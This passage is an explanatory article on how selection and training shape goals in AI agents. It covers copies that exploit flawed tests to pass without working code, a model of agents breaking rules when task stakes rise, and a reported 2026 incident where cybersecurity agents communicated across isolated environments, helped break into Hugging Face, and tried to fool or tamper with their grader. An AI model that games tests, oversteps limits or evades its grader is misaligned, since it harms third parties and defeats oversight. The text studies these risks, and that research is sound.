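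The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication instead of evolution in the wild. A breeder can favour docile animals that would do badly in a forest, and developers can favour obedient AI systems, even in a competitive market, if that is what customers want. Selection would then serve people's interests as long as people control which systems get copied, but would do so much less well if AI systems began copying themselves without anyone's approval.

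People can also select the wrong thing even when they fully control selection. Karl Sims controlled every part of his experiment and still got creatures that fell over instead of walking. A breeder at least sees all of an animal's behaviour for years, while a developer may see only whether a system passed a test.

### The same behaviour from different motivations

Even a perfect test lets developers directly control only an agent's behaviour. Brennan and colleagues write that "selection acts only on what the agent does", whatever its objectives. Agents that behave alike can therefore survive the same selection with different motivations.

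Suppose developers run many copies of a coding assistant and keep copying those whose programs pass a set of tests. At first, 70% of the copies have the goal of writing a working program, 20% have the goal of passing the tests, and 10% follow learned routines without any goal. If all three kinds pass 80% of the time, selection never changes their shares. This is the earlier equation for Δp with w₁ = w₂.

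Now suppose a flaw in the tests lets a program pass without working. The copies whose goal is to pass use the flaw and always pass, while the others still pass 80% of the time.

| Rounds with the flawed tests | Wants a working program | Wants to pass the tests | Follows routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 4% |

Until the flaw appears, the outcome depends entirely on how common each motivation was at the start. In a language model, those starting frequencies depend on earlier training, much of it on text written by people with goals of their own. We can't learn what this earlier training produces from simulations that start from random weights.

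Gradient training changes one network instead of selecting among copies, so the comparison with evolution isn't exact. Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour may respond differently to the same update, for example because one is simpler to learn. But the reward itself doesn't favour either one.

### Finishing the task or following the rule

Selection controls how often an agent breaks a rule to finish its task, and Brennan and colleagues model this. Their model uses the same mathematics as the example of wet and dry years, but the copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, agents in the fastest-growing lineage choose the task 80% of the time.

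Brennan and colleagues use the term "sandbox" for a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. A sandbox favours a lineage that always chooses the task, but that lineage would die out the first time another environment rewarded conduct.

A designer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the two objectives. The probability that it chooses the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_T × u_T − θ_C × u_C))

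where u_T and u_C measure how much is at stake for the task and for the rule, and θ_T and θ_C are the weights. In Brennan and colleagues' main example, the best weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. Take a rule with stakes of 2.5 that people never want the agent to break. The agent breaks it 0.5% of the time when the stakes of the task are 1, about half the time when they are 3.4, and 99.6% of the time when they are 6. A valuable enough task can thus make it break any rule.

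An agent that learns from experience can avoid this problem. In the simplest version, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of times the environment rewarded the task there. When people provide the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded only conduct, the agent breaks the rule 1/102 of the time, or about 1%. If it then enters a sandbox, it gradually unlearns the rule.

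| Memory | Encounters that rewarded only conduct | Sandbox encounters until it breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Adjusts by 10% after each encounter | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

("Likely" means a probability of at least 50%, if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter.)

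More socialization delays a complete reversal much longer than it delays the first violation, and having many copies brings the first violation forward again. By Brennan and colleagues' formula, an evaluator checking 100 copies at each encounter would reduce the 37 encounters in the third row to about 4.

They also trained small neural networks on a problem of this kind. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Of these, the ones that kept training on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Those that trained only on the latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation.

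Other networks learned from the rewards for their own actions. After socialization, they always followed the rule in the situations they had trained on, where the task's stakes went up to 3. When the stakes rose to 6, they broke it 83% of the time without rehearsal and 69% with it. These are averages over only five runs, but they show that networks can follow a rule perfectly in training and still break it often outside training.

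Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models work this way. Their main result requires all copies to face the same judgement at once. If each copy had its own independent judge, always choosing the task would be the best policy in the 80% example. The model also starts with both objectives in place, so it can't explain where goals come from. Its learner doesn't need to expect an outcome, because it only repeats what the environment has rewarded.

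### Evidence from trained systems

Trained AI systems sometimes behave as if they had goals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks, each in its own isolated computing environment. Brennan and colleagues recount that the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded the agents.

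For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended solution was blocked, and agents broke rules to complete the task another way. Trying new means when the usual ones fail is a traditional sign of pursuing a goal. But this wasn't a controlled test, and the investigators also found that some agents refused to take part and others helped without benefiting themselves. Brennan and colleagues stress that such observations don't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

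Researchers can learn more by looking inside a system. They can decode a feature of the world from a network's internal activity, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, then overwrite that activity to check whether the system uses the feature. Richens and colleagues cite 2025 research by Bush and others as a sign that systems trained without an explicit world model may still plan. If altering a system's internal plan changes its later moves to match the new plan, the plan is probably guiding its behavior. Such a test could not show that planning evolved in the river task, because Barnes and colleagues designed the network that turns sub-goals into moves.

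A system can also have a goal but fail to achieve it because it lacks an ability. A stone doesn't move towards a piece of cheese next to it, but we can't tell from this whether it wants the cheese, because it can't move at all. Rajcic and Søgaard, who use this example, describe how Everitt and colleagues (2025) address the problem. They first measure what a system can do in controlled settings, then compute the best it could achieve with those abilities and compare this with what it actually does.

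Suppose a language model succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time when a researcher tests them separately. If it used its abilities fully and the steps were independent, it would complete a task requiring both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A success rate of 80% would suggest that it is pursuing the goal about as well as it can, while 50% would suggest that it isn't, or that combining the steps takes an ability the separate tests missed. A researcher can't tell from a simulation's fitness score whether an agent lacks the ability or the goal, because either lowers the score in the same way.

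The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues makes a similar allowance for a language model's mistaken beliefs.

Tests like these examine the system in question directly, so researchers don't have to extrapolate from an agent with 36 weights. They can also include situations where two possible goals lead to different actions. But they can't show why a system has a goal, because each trained model has only one training history. To find out why, researchers need to repeat the training under different conditions, which is easy with small evolved agents but expensive with large models. Rajcic and Søgaard also want more research on how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

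Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two approaches. Researchers would train an open-weight language model (one whose weights are public) first with human feedback and then in a sandbox, or in the reverse order. Only some versions would rehearse their earlier training. The researchers would then measure how often each version broke a rule as the task became more valuable.

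Researchers could add a devaluation test by making the task pointless halfway through. If the user told the model to stop, it might stop out of habit. A stricter test would leave the model to infer that the result was no longer useful, from a kind of evidence absent from its training, and check whether it continued the task.
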